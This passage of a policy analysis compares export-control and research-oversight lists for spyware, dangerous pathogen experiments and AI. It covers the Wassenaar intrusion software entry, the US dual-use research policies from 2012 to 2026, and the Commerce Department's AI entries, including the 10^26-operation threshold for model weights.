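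### Control by recipient and purpose

In American law, the definition of intrusion software now brings a large group of tools and know-how under control, and ACE then releases most of them according to who receives them and why. The critics of 2015 and 2016 had proposed something similar when they asked officials to consider whether the owner consented or to single out sales to governments. The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* still used both ideas in August 2026.

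This approach suits spyware because a bank's staff can use the same tool to protect the bank that secret police use to harm a dissident. It would suit a hazardous AI method only if the danger depended on who had the method.

However, ACE requires researchers to find out who they are dealing with. In one of the bureau's worked examples, an American specialist trains the security staff of a partner company in a country such as China. ACE covers the training, but the specialist needs a licence for the same material if a few government officials, or consultants who work for them, accept an invitation to attend.

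One company told the bureau that the rule would require it to check people's government ties before communicating with them, which would discourage work with foreign researchers. The bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the rule to stop governments in Group D from obtaining the items through intermediaries. The disclosure exemption reduces the problem, because know-how sent to get a flaw fixed needs no licence even if a government receives it. Checking is harder in informal exchanges between researchers, particularly when they know each other only by online names.

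### Hacking Team's licence

The amendments helped researchers, but whether the entry kept spyware from repressive governments depended on the officials who issued licences.

The European Union applied the Wassenaar entry from the start of 2015. That year Italy's economic development ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell to customers in dozens of countries without asking permission for each sale. The ministry revoked the licence in spring 2016, about nine months after the company's documents leaked, so the company then needed separate permission for each sale outside the European Union.

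Hacking Team's sales before 2015 are mostly a case of under-inclusion, because the European list had no entry for spyware as such. The intrusion software entry did cover the company's sales under the global licence, but the licence allowed them. Hinck gives Hacking Team's main product as an example of what the entry covered, so the definition was not at fault in 2015.

The business also continued after the revocation. New owners renamed the company Memento Labs in 2019, and in October 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported finding Memento Labs' spyware in attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus.

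### The FinFisher prosecution

FinFisher's case was different, because the German government said it had issued no licences for spyware exports since 2015. In 2017 a website posing as a page for Turkish opposition marchers offered visitors an app containing FinFisher's spyware. Four organisations, including the German branch of Reporters Without Borders, filed a criminal complaint in 2019. The authorities searched the company's premises in 2020, and it filed for insolvency in early 2022. In May 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

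If the charges are right, the entry covered the sale and gave prosecutors an offence to charge. The sale went ahead because the sellers ignored the rule and nobody enforced it in time. This case also counts as covered but allowed, although the failure was in enforcement rather than licensing, since the sellers never applied for a licence that could be refused.

### NSO Group and control by name

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so no member state could refuse NSO a licence to export from Israel. But Israeli law adopts the Wassenaar controls automatically, as Hinck points out. The controls therefore covered Pegasus, but Israel's defence ministry licensed NSO's sales, so Israeli membership would probably have changed little.

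In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, on its Entity List, which names foreign companies, organisations and people that American exporters need a licence to supply. According to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), the department adopted a "presumption of denial", meaning officials will normally refuse the licence.

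Officials can list a company based on its customers and conduct, without having to define spyware in a way that distinguishes it from security tools. Listing NSO restricts what it can buy from American suppliers, but it can still sell Pegasus to anyone its own government approves.

NSO was still in business four years later. In October 2025 an American judge barred it from targeting users of the messaging service WhatsApp and cut the punitive damages a jury had awarded WhatsApp from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The order restricts the break-ins themselves, which an export rule does not, but it protects only WhatsApp users.

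Companies can also change faster than a list of names can be updated. Messieh (2024), in *Markets matter*, describes the spyware seller Intellexa as a "complex web of holding companies and vendors". Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, found that NSO's former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, was involved in several new cybersecurity ventures with old colleagues. Listing NSO did not restrict what its former staff could build elsewhere, though this does not show that Hulio went back to selling spyware.

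To address corporate structures, the Commerce Department expanded its controls in September 2025 to cover affiliates of certain listed companies. It suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### The trade today

Nobody has a reliable figure for worldwide spyware sales. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) counted 435 entities in 42 countries involved in the market, including investors, suppliers and individuals as well as spyware makers. The second edition, *Mythical Beasts* (Messieh, 2025), found more investors in the United States than in any other country. In October 2025, NSO confirmed that American investors had acquired it. Some of the money therefore comes from a Wassenaar Arrangement member state, but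 the intrusion software entry covers exports, not investment.

Some companies break into computers for clients but do not sell the software they use. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that American lawmakers had asked the Commerce Department to blacklist Appin, an Indian "hack for hire" company. A 2023 Reuters investigation described Appin as stealing secrets from executives, politicians and military officials around the world. India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017, but the intrusion software entry covers equipment, software and know-how, and the American rules that apply it do not control services. A company that breaks into a computer for a client and hands over the stolen files may never export anything on the list.

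### The definition and the licensing decisions

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team before 2015 | Under-inclusion | The European list had no entry for spyware |
| Hacking Team, 2015–16 | Covered but allowed | Italy granted a global licence |
| FinFisher's alleged sale to Turkey | Covered but allowed | Prosecutors acted years after the sale |
| NSO Group | Outside any member's jurisdiction | Israel licensed the sales under its own law |
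| Cheap retail spyware | Under-inclusion | The entry exempts products that anyone can buy |
| Hacking as a service | Under-inclusion | The entry covers products and know-how |

Most of the failure in the best-known cases came from licensing and enforcement. After 2015 the definition covered the main products of all three companies, and no rewording would have stopped Italy or Israel from approving sales. The definition contributed more to the failure to control cheap spyware and hired hackers, but the drafters had reason to exclude retail software, because controlling it would have restricted many security tools.

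Licensing figures suggest that European governments rarely refused to let companies export surveillance technology. In 2017 a group of European journalists collected data from more than a dozen governments in the European Union and counted 317 licences granted since 2014 and 14 refused, a refusal rate of about 4%. The figures cover other surveillance equipment as well as spyware. The low refusal rate does not prove that officials were careless, because exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal, and some of the buyers were presumably police forces in democracies.

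In 2016 Alan Cohn, a lawyer for a group of security companies, told the journalist Karen Epper Hoffman that a list-based regime was the wrong way to keep spyware from abusive governments. He thought it would hurt defenders more than bad actors, who would ignore it. FinFisher's managers may have ignored it, but Hacking Team and NSO did not need to, because their governments gave them permission to export.

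The public record probably makes the controls look worse than they were, because sales that go wrong can come to light through infected phones, leaked contracts and court cases, but there is usually no public trace when a company abandons a sale for fear of a refusal.

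## Lists of experiments of concern in biology

The entries for encryption and intrusion software describe things people have made, or the know-how for making them. In biology, American officials have listed research activities instead, which is closer to what a list of hazardous AI research would have to do.

The list began with the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report that a committee of scientific advisers published in 2004. The committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", which it wanted scientists to discuss with informed colleagues before doing them, or at least before publishing them in full. They were experiments that would:

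1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. make it possible to turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon, for example by synthesising smallpox virus.

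Like the old encryption entry, this list describes results and names hardly any techniques. Officials could test an encryption program by running it, but a reviewer has to predict what an experiment will produce before anyone does it.

The seven kinds were also broad. The National Academies committee noted that most experiments on disease-causing bacteria and viruses try to find out what makes them harmful, often by switching genes on and off. A lot of ordinary microbiology could therefore fit the third kind, so the committee used the list only to start a review. The roughly 400 local biosafety committees already registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, would look at each project first and send the difficult ones to a national panel.

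The committee preferred review to regulations that defined acceptable research, because it thought experts had to weigh danger against benefit case by case. It had looked at three controversial papers. Many scientists thought one, on making poliovirus from scratch, gave terrorists no obvious advantage. The other two, including an Australian study of mousepox, carried more risk, but the committee did not conclude that journals should have rejected them.

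### Fifteen agents and seven effects

In March 2012, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) made the idea of listing experiments of concern into a rule for research that the government funded or carried out. The Department of Health and Human Services describes the policy's scope as 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiments. The agents included Ebola virus, smallpox virus, highly pathogenic bird flu and the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax. Aftergood (2012) reports in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* that officials chose the agents and toxins with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or economic damage.

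The seven effects resembled the 2004 list, but officials merged drug resistance with escaping detection and dropped weapons as a separate heading. They also added two effects: making a population more susceptible to an agent, and recreating a listed agent that had died out.

A project needed review only if it used a listed agent and also produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce a listed effect. The University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background* describes the two lists as defining the research "when combined". Reviewers then had to decide whether someone could directly misuse the results to do serious and widespread harm. If so, the response could range from extra precautions to classifying the research or ending its funding.

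Suppose that of 10,000 projects studying pathogens, 500 (5%) use a listed agent and 1,000 (10%) could produce a listed effect. If the two features are unrelated, only 50 projects have both. Requiring both therefore exempts a lot of harmless work, but it also exempts 950 projects that could produce a listed effect in an unlisted agent. Exempting those is safe only if the danger depends on the agent.

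Researchers could also tell more easily from the list of agents than from the list of effects whether their work might be covered. A biologist knows whether the laboratory works with Ebola virus, and most biologists could stop after checking the list of agents, without having to predict an experiment's effects.

### The bird flu studies

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin reported that they had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people.

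This research fits both parts of the 2012 policy because it involved a listed virus and made that virus better able to spread. However, the case is a weak test of the policy because officials issued the policy in the middle of the dispute and knew about the research when they wrote it.

Even after the research was identified, it was unclear what to do with it. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which grew out of a proposal by the 2004 committee, recommended that the two papers leave out key details. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both in full. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper but not for Fouchier's, according to *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service in Minnesota. Flu researchers also voluntarily stopped their H5N1 work until January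 2013, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

The Dutch government had no comparable policy on experiments. It turned to export control because officials saw that as the only instrument they had, according to a presentation published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. They told Fouchier he needed a licence to send his manuscript to the American journal *Science*.

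Fouchier replied that the study was basic scientific research, which European export rules exempt. But the exemption does not cover work that is mainly practical, and he weakened his claim by also saying that the study would help with surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. Heijdra, a Dutch official, said that a detailed analysis of the law had shown that the exemption did not apply (the exchange appears in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*).

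Fouchier vowed never to apply for an export licence, then applied under protest and received one in April 2012. Refusing could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). His employer went to court over the principle, and in September 2013 a district court sided with the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court told officials to interpret the exemptions strictly and held that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research.

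An appeals court annulled that judgment in mid-2015 on the grounds that the government had already granted the licence, so the lower court should not have taken the case. The Dutch courts therefore left open whether a virologist needs permission to publish this kind of research. Lists in both the Netherlands and the United States covered the bird flu manuscript, but both countries allowed its publication.

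### The horsepox synthesis

In January 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a paper describing how they had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that poses little danger to people. They hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox. Vaccination had eradicated the disease by 1980, and most people now have no immunity to it.

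The 15 agents included smallpox virus but not horsepox. The effect that covered recreating extinct agents did not apply to horsepox either, because it was limited to agents on the list. If the critics are right about the danger, this is a clear case of under-inclusion. They may be overstating the danger, since scientists had known since the poliovirus paper that they could build a virus from scratch. But poxviruses are much larger and harder to make.

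Adding horsepox to the list would not have solved the problem, because a scientist could have demonstrated the same method with another harmless relative of smallpox. The hazard was the method, which could be used on other viruses. A list of AI research that covered only the largest models could have a similar gap, since researchers often develop a method on a small model first.

The 2004 list might have handled horsepox better, because it gave smallpox synthesis as an example and named no fixed set of agents. A reviewer could have asked whether horsepox was similar enough to smallpox to be of concern.

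The American policy did not apply to the Alberta team, which worked in Canada with money from a private company. Funding also limited which research the rules covered inside the United States. In 2022, critics asked why a Boston University study of a modified coronavirus had not gone through federal review. University officials answered that the government had not funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

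### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy with two categories. The first still paired agents with effects, but it expanded the list from the 15 agents to all "select agents" (the pathogens and toxins whose possession the government already regulates) and some other dangerous microbes.

The second category covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" and did not depend on a list of agents. It applied if scientists could reasonably expect their work to make a pathogen more dangerous in certain ways, and the resulting pathogen to be capable of causing a severe pandemic. A project that began with an obscure virus could therefore still need the strictest review. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains that officials chose the new name partly because the older term, "gain of function", was vague.

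The policy would have sent more studies to special review, but it was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. Extinct pathogens would have received the closest scrutiny, but horsepox would probably still have escaped that scrutiny because it is not itself a pandemic threat.

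Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy, and by 9 May no other agency had told institutions what to do instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

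NIH defined the research to be stopped as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin better able to cause disease or spread. The University of Maine told its staff that NIH would end support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts thought the order's wording was so broad that it could halt useful, low-risk studies.

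### The rules in late 2026

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It removes the list of agents but keeps the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word.

Federal money may no longer pay for research that meets two conditions:

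- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven effects in a biological agent.
- It "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

If a project only might have one of these effects, an independent national body must first confirm that it is not of the prohibited kind. "Biological agent" covers any microbe that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials, so the condition about consequences must now exclude most of the research that the list of 15 agents used to exclude. The drafters' examples of consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, trade losses in agriculture, and an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is itself dangerous.

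| | 2012 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 15 | Select agents and some others, plus any agent the work could turn into a pandemic threat | Any harmful biological agent |
| Bird flu studies | Review | Review | No federal funding |
| Horsepox synthesis, if federally funded | No review | Probably no review | Possibly no federal funding |

The new wording can cover horsepox because it includes any extinct agent and counts dangerous knowledge as a harm. But a biologist who could once check a list of 15 names now has to predict effects on hospitals and trade. A scientist who fails to recognise and report prohibited research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

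The prohibition still depends on funding. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must report relevant work funded by other sources, but the government only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar procedures.

The agencies had until 18 October to set up the national review body. They had until 17 November to publish guidance, although the policy also allows 180 days for it, which would end in mid-January 2027. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both are in place. The projects were still on hold in September 2026, according to the NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

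### Burden and consistency

The 2025 suspensions provide one of the few figures on how much research the rules have held up. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that they affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Tuberculosis was not one of the 2012 policy's 15 agents, so that policy would not have covered about 20 of the 40 projects.

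Critics regard the tuberculosis projects as low-risk because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. This argument is reasonable for most tuberculosis research, but not for an experiment that makes the disease harder to treat, and the total does not distinguish between the two kinds of research. The total also leaves out projects that scientists never proposed and the time they spent working out whether the rules applied.

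Lipsitch liked the 2026 policy less than the 2024 one. He thinks agencies could apply it in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). His complaint about vagueness deserves more weight than the same complaint from a laboratory that wants less oversight, because he has long argued for more control. The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many such laboratories, said the broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

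There is little direct evidence on how consistently institutions classify the same project. The best test would be to send identical proposals to many review committees and compare their answers. The bird flu dispute gives some reason to expect disagreement, because Fouchier and the Dutch government classified the same manuscript in opposite ways and the American board was not unanimous about it. However, that case was unusually hard, and the board was deciding whether the research should be published, not whether it belonged on a list.

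The 2026 policy could produce better evidence. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals involve prohibited or potentially prohibited work, and the national review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. These audits can find hazardous projects that institutions missed, but not harmless ones that they flagged.

### Ranking data instead of experiments

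The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The rules for dangerous experiments apply once someone plans to make the agent. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes controls at an earlier stage, on the data that developers use to train AI models for biology.

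The five "Biosecurity Data Levels" (BDL) classify data by how much it is expected to contribute to dangerous capabilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of who uses the data |
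| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics infect new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Users prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural strains | Screening in advance |

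At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing system. They would bring their programs to the data, and only checked results could leave.

Some evidence suggests that data matters this much. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model then did badly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This suggests that leaving data out of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, offers little protection if others can get the data and train the model on it.

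The boundaries between the levels are less certain. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model mainly learns capabilities close to the information in its data, and that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can infer what a virus does from enough sequences, BDL-1 data could be as dangerous as BDL-3 data, and the ranking would have to change.

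A list of inputs has an advantage over a list of experiments, because an official can examine a dataset that already exists instead of predicting what an experiment will produce. But applying the levels still requires predicting what a model will learn. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the earlier American policies for asking non-experts what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, then use the same phrase to define their own levels. They want an independent board to replace that phrase with objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal, and the rules would apply to private laboratories as well as federally funded ones.

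The proposal covers only newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when sharing data quickly can save lives.

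## American attempts to list AI technologies

Since 2018 the US Commerce Department has tried three times to add AI to its export controls, and each attempt covered less than the last. The first named whole fields of research, and the second named a single type of software for analysing aerial images. The third named the weights (the numbers a model learns during training) of very large models.

### Eleven fields of AI

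The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the department to identify "emerging technologies" that matter to national security and to control their export. On 19 November 2018 the department asked the public how to do this. Its notice gave a "representative list" of technologies and allowed 30 days for comments, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2018). AI was one of 14 categories, and the notice divided it into eleven parts:

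- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error
- computer vision
- expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing, such as machine translation
- planning, including scheduling and game playing
- audio and video manipulation, such as deepfakes
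- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

None of these categories had a threshold. As a control entry, "neural networks and deep learning" would cover both a phone keyboard that predicts the next word and software that picks targets for a missile. It would have covered nearly all the AI work of the following years, hazardous and harmless. Some of the fields were also not emerging, since companies had sold expert systems in the 1980s.

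The change would have been large, because most of these technologies were only lightly controlled at the time. ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Department Requests Public Comments for Emerging Technologies’ Export Controls* gives the example of EAR99, the residual class for unlisted items. Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018) points out that listing a technology could also oblige foreign investors to declare their stakes in companies that develop it. A broad entry could therefore have affected the funding of almost any AI start-up. Mondaq's *Commerce Starts to Identify and Control Emerging Technologies with CFIUS Implication* predicted significant changes for research and development.

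Companies and universities objected mainly to the breadth of the categories. They also argued that much of the knowledge was already public or available abroad, and that controls would drive research out of the United States. However, the department had published a list of topics for discussion, not a draft rule, and it did not propose to remove the exclusion for fundamental research, so most university science would have remained unrestricted. The burden would have fallen on companies, which might have needed a licence to show a foreign engineer in their own offices unpublished work on speech recognition, for example.

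The department never turned the eleven fields into controls. It did restrict exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, but it defined those chips by their measured performance and did not use the phrase "AI chipsets".

### Software for analysing aerial images

In January 2020, by contrast, the department restricted one narrow category of software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created an entry, 0D521, for software that trains a neural network to find objects in pictures taken from above, or in "point clouds", which are sets of measured points in space. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The bureau justified the entry by saying that such software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

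The entry covered only software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network that looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. The software also had to have all four features listed in the entry.

| Required feature | A similar program without it |
|---|---|
| A graphical interface in which the user picks out examples of the object, and of things that are not the object | Reads a file of examples that someone labelled in another program |
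| Adjusts the positive examples to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation | Trains on examples in many sizes and orientations |
| Trains a deep convolutional neural network to detect the object | Trains another type of network, such as a transformer |
| Finds the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern with that of the examples | Relies on the network's output without that matching step |

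A programmer could avoid the entry by removing whichever feature was easiest to do without, probably the graphical interface. Another way was to split the program in two, with one part for labelling images and another for training the network. Officials might have argued that two programs sold together were really one, but there was little in the wording to support this.

The entry limited over-inclusion. It did not cover a hospital's use of the same kind of network to find tumours in scans, because scans of patients are not geospatial. But an insurer's program for counting houses could still be covered, since the bureau's examples of objects included houses as well as vehicles.

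The entry was temporary from the start, because items in its class drop to EAR99 after one year unless officials extend the period or move them to a permanent entry. The United States proposed the control to the other Wassenaar states within the first year, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the American entry a second time, to January 2023. It is uncertain whether the entry lasted beyond that date.

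### Model weights and the 10²⁶ threshold

The third attempt came in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) mostly dealt with chips, but it also created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

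A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces, or tokens, in its training data. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion weights, all in use, and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 7,900 years to reach 10²⁶, and 32,000 such chips would need about three months.

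The bureau chose to count operations because a model's performance generally rises with the computation used to train it, at least when the design stays the same. The count also lets developers know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, because they set a "compute budget" before they start training. The bureau admitted that the count was only a proxy and said it would consider better measures.

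Officials based the threshold on which models they thought they could still contain, as well as on danger. The bureau said that models below 10²⁶ had already shown "concerning capabilities". But companies had stored those models' weights around the world and foreign developers had similar models, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

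Exporters would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. An exception would have exempted many transfers to companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if the recipient met security conditions. Officials would normally have refused applications for other destinations. The rule would also have applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology.

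Anyone abroad could still use a covered model through an app or a programming interface, without receiving its weights. Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners could also let foreign employees work with the weights without a deemed export licence. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could therefore have kept working, which the 2018 list had put in doubt.

### What the operation count misses

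Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed halved each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about a quarter as many by the end of 2026, and a model with that ability would fall well below the threshold. To keep catching the same ability, officials would have to lower the threshold every year, whereas they have repeatedly raised the limit on computers. A lower threshold would also cover many more developers.

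JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that a model's architecture can also change the count significantly. For example, some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The table applies the rule of thumb to three invented models and to the genome model Evo 2.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training data, in tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
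| Uses all of its trillion weights | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Uses a tenth of its trillion weights | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Small model trained on a larger model's answers | 50 billion | 2 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | No |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | about 9 trillion | about 2 × 10²⁴ | No |

Training Evo 2 took about a fiftieth of the operations set as the threshold. Adding the viruses that its developers left out of the training data would not take many more. The bureau's own example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help amateurs make weapons. Such a model would probably fall below a threshold suited to general-purpose models.

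The entry's definition of "operations" included later training, such as fine-tuning, so a developer could not stop the main training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then add a long second phase without crossing the threshold. However, it did not include the computation a model uses to answer questions. Many models do better on hard problems when they can work for longer or make many attempts, so a model just below the threshold might outperform one just above it. The user has to pay for this extra computation each time and needs chips to do it, so controls on chips have an advantage over a training threshold.

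Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, is a larger gap. The third model in the table would fall far below the threshold, but it might acquire much of the ability of a teacher that took 200 times as many operations to train. The rule did not restrict access through a programming interface, so a foreign company could collect the teacher's answers without obtaining its weights. The definition also excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data", so a company could argue that using a large model to write training material was part of collecting data, and leave that computation out of its total.

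The operation count could also cover harmless models. According to JOLT Digest, training on images and audio can take even more operations than training on text. A company that made a very large model for producing films might therefore have needed a licence to export its weights, even if the model contained no useful information about weapons.

### How open-weight releases raised the threshold

Entry 4E091 did not cover a model once its developer had published the weights. Another company could then train the model further, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or in some cases more, and keep the result private without the entry covering it.

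A further note released closed models that were no better than the best open one. To apply it, officials would estimate how many operations a developer needed to train a model as capable as the best published model, judging capability by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If that number is F, the threshold in practice was whichever was larger:

T = max(10²⁶, F)

If the best open model was as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one for free.

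The wording didn't quite match that reasoning, because it compared models by the number of operations used to train them instead of by their abilities. A company with unusually efficient methods could use fewer operations than F to train a model that beat the best open one. The bureau's explanation suggests that the entry should cover this model, but its text could be read as exempting it.

In January 2025 the exclusion seemed to carry little risk, because the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in excluding open models, since small research groups used them to study safety and small companies used them to build products such as translation software. It concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks.

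The exclusion would remove more closed models from the list if open models came closer to the best closed ones. Suppose the computation behind the largest models grows fourfold each year, and open models trail in computation by about as long as they trail in benchmark scores. If the largest closed model took 10²⁷ operations and open models were a year behind, F would be 2.5 × 10²⁶. With a gap of three months, F would be about 7 × 10²⁶, so the entry would cover only closed models that took at least 70% of the largest one's computation. Each model would leave the list about three months after it reached the frontier.

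*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions mattered more than the threshold and made the rule "largely symbolic". That is too strong if the aim was to keep a lead over China, since even a few months may be useful in a military competition and each new model renews the lead. If the aim was to stop terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon, the description is about right, because they can wait until an open model catches up and nobody can withdraw that model after its release.

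The exclusion also made publication the easiest way to avoid the restrictions. The US government would probably have refused to let an American company send a covered model's weights to a Brazilian bank, but the company could have posted the same weights online for anyone to download, including the bank.

Removing the exclusion would have closed that route for American developers, but it would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its own models. It would also have required people to get permission before publishing, which is what Bernstein challenged in the 1990s. The argument for treating source code as speech was that programmers read it to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them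 should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The Trump administration has so far left open models alone as well. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, but the framework apparently does not cover open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

### Why the entry covered weights and not methods

The 2018 list had named fields of research. Entry 4E091 controlled only one product of that research, the weights of trained models. It excluded network design, training code and almost everything researchers write in papers.

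The bureau had good reasons for this choice. Model designs and their supporting code are often public, and where they are secret, a competitor may find it much easier to work them out than to train new weights. A model without trained weights produces meaningless output, so someone who steals only the method still needs thousands of advanced chips to train a model, and the bureau controlled those chips separately. Stolen weights provide a working model and make it easier to remove the developer's safeguards.

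Weights are also easier to define than methods. They are a file that the owner can identify, the owner knows roughly how much computation went into it, and only a few companies can produce one above the threshold. Researchers can share a method in conversation, and two experts may disagree about whether it is new. An entry for methods would have brought back the problems of the intrusion software entry, under which a researcher could send an exploit abroad but might need a licence to explain it.

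But this reasoning holds only if dangerous models remain expensive to train. The more efficient a new method is, the less protection the chip controls give, and the more likely the resulting model is to fall below 10²⁶ operations. The most hazardous discovery in AI might be a way to get dangerous abilities from a few hundred chips, and entry 4E091 would have covered neither the discovery nor the model. The biology rules had a similar weakness in the horsepox case, where the hazard was a method that scientists could demonstrate on an unlisted virus.

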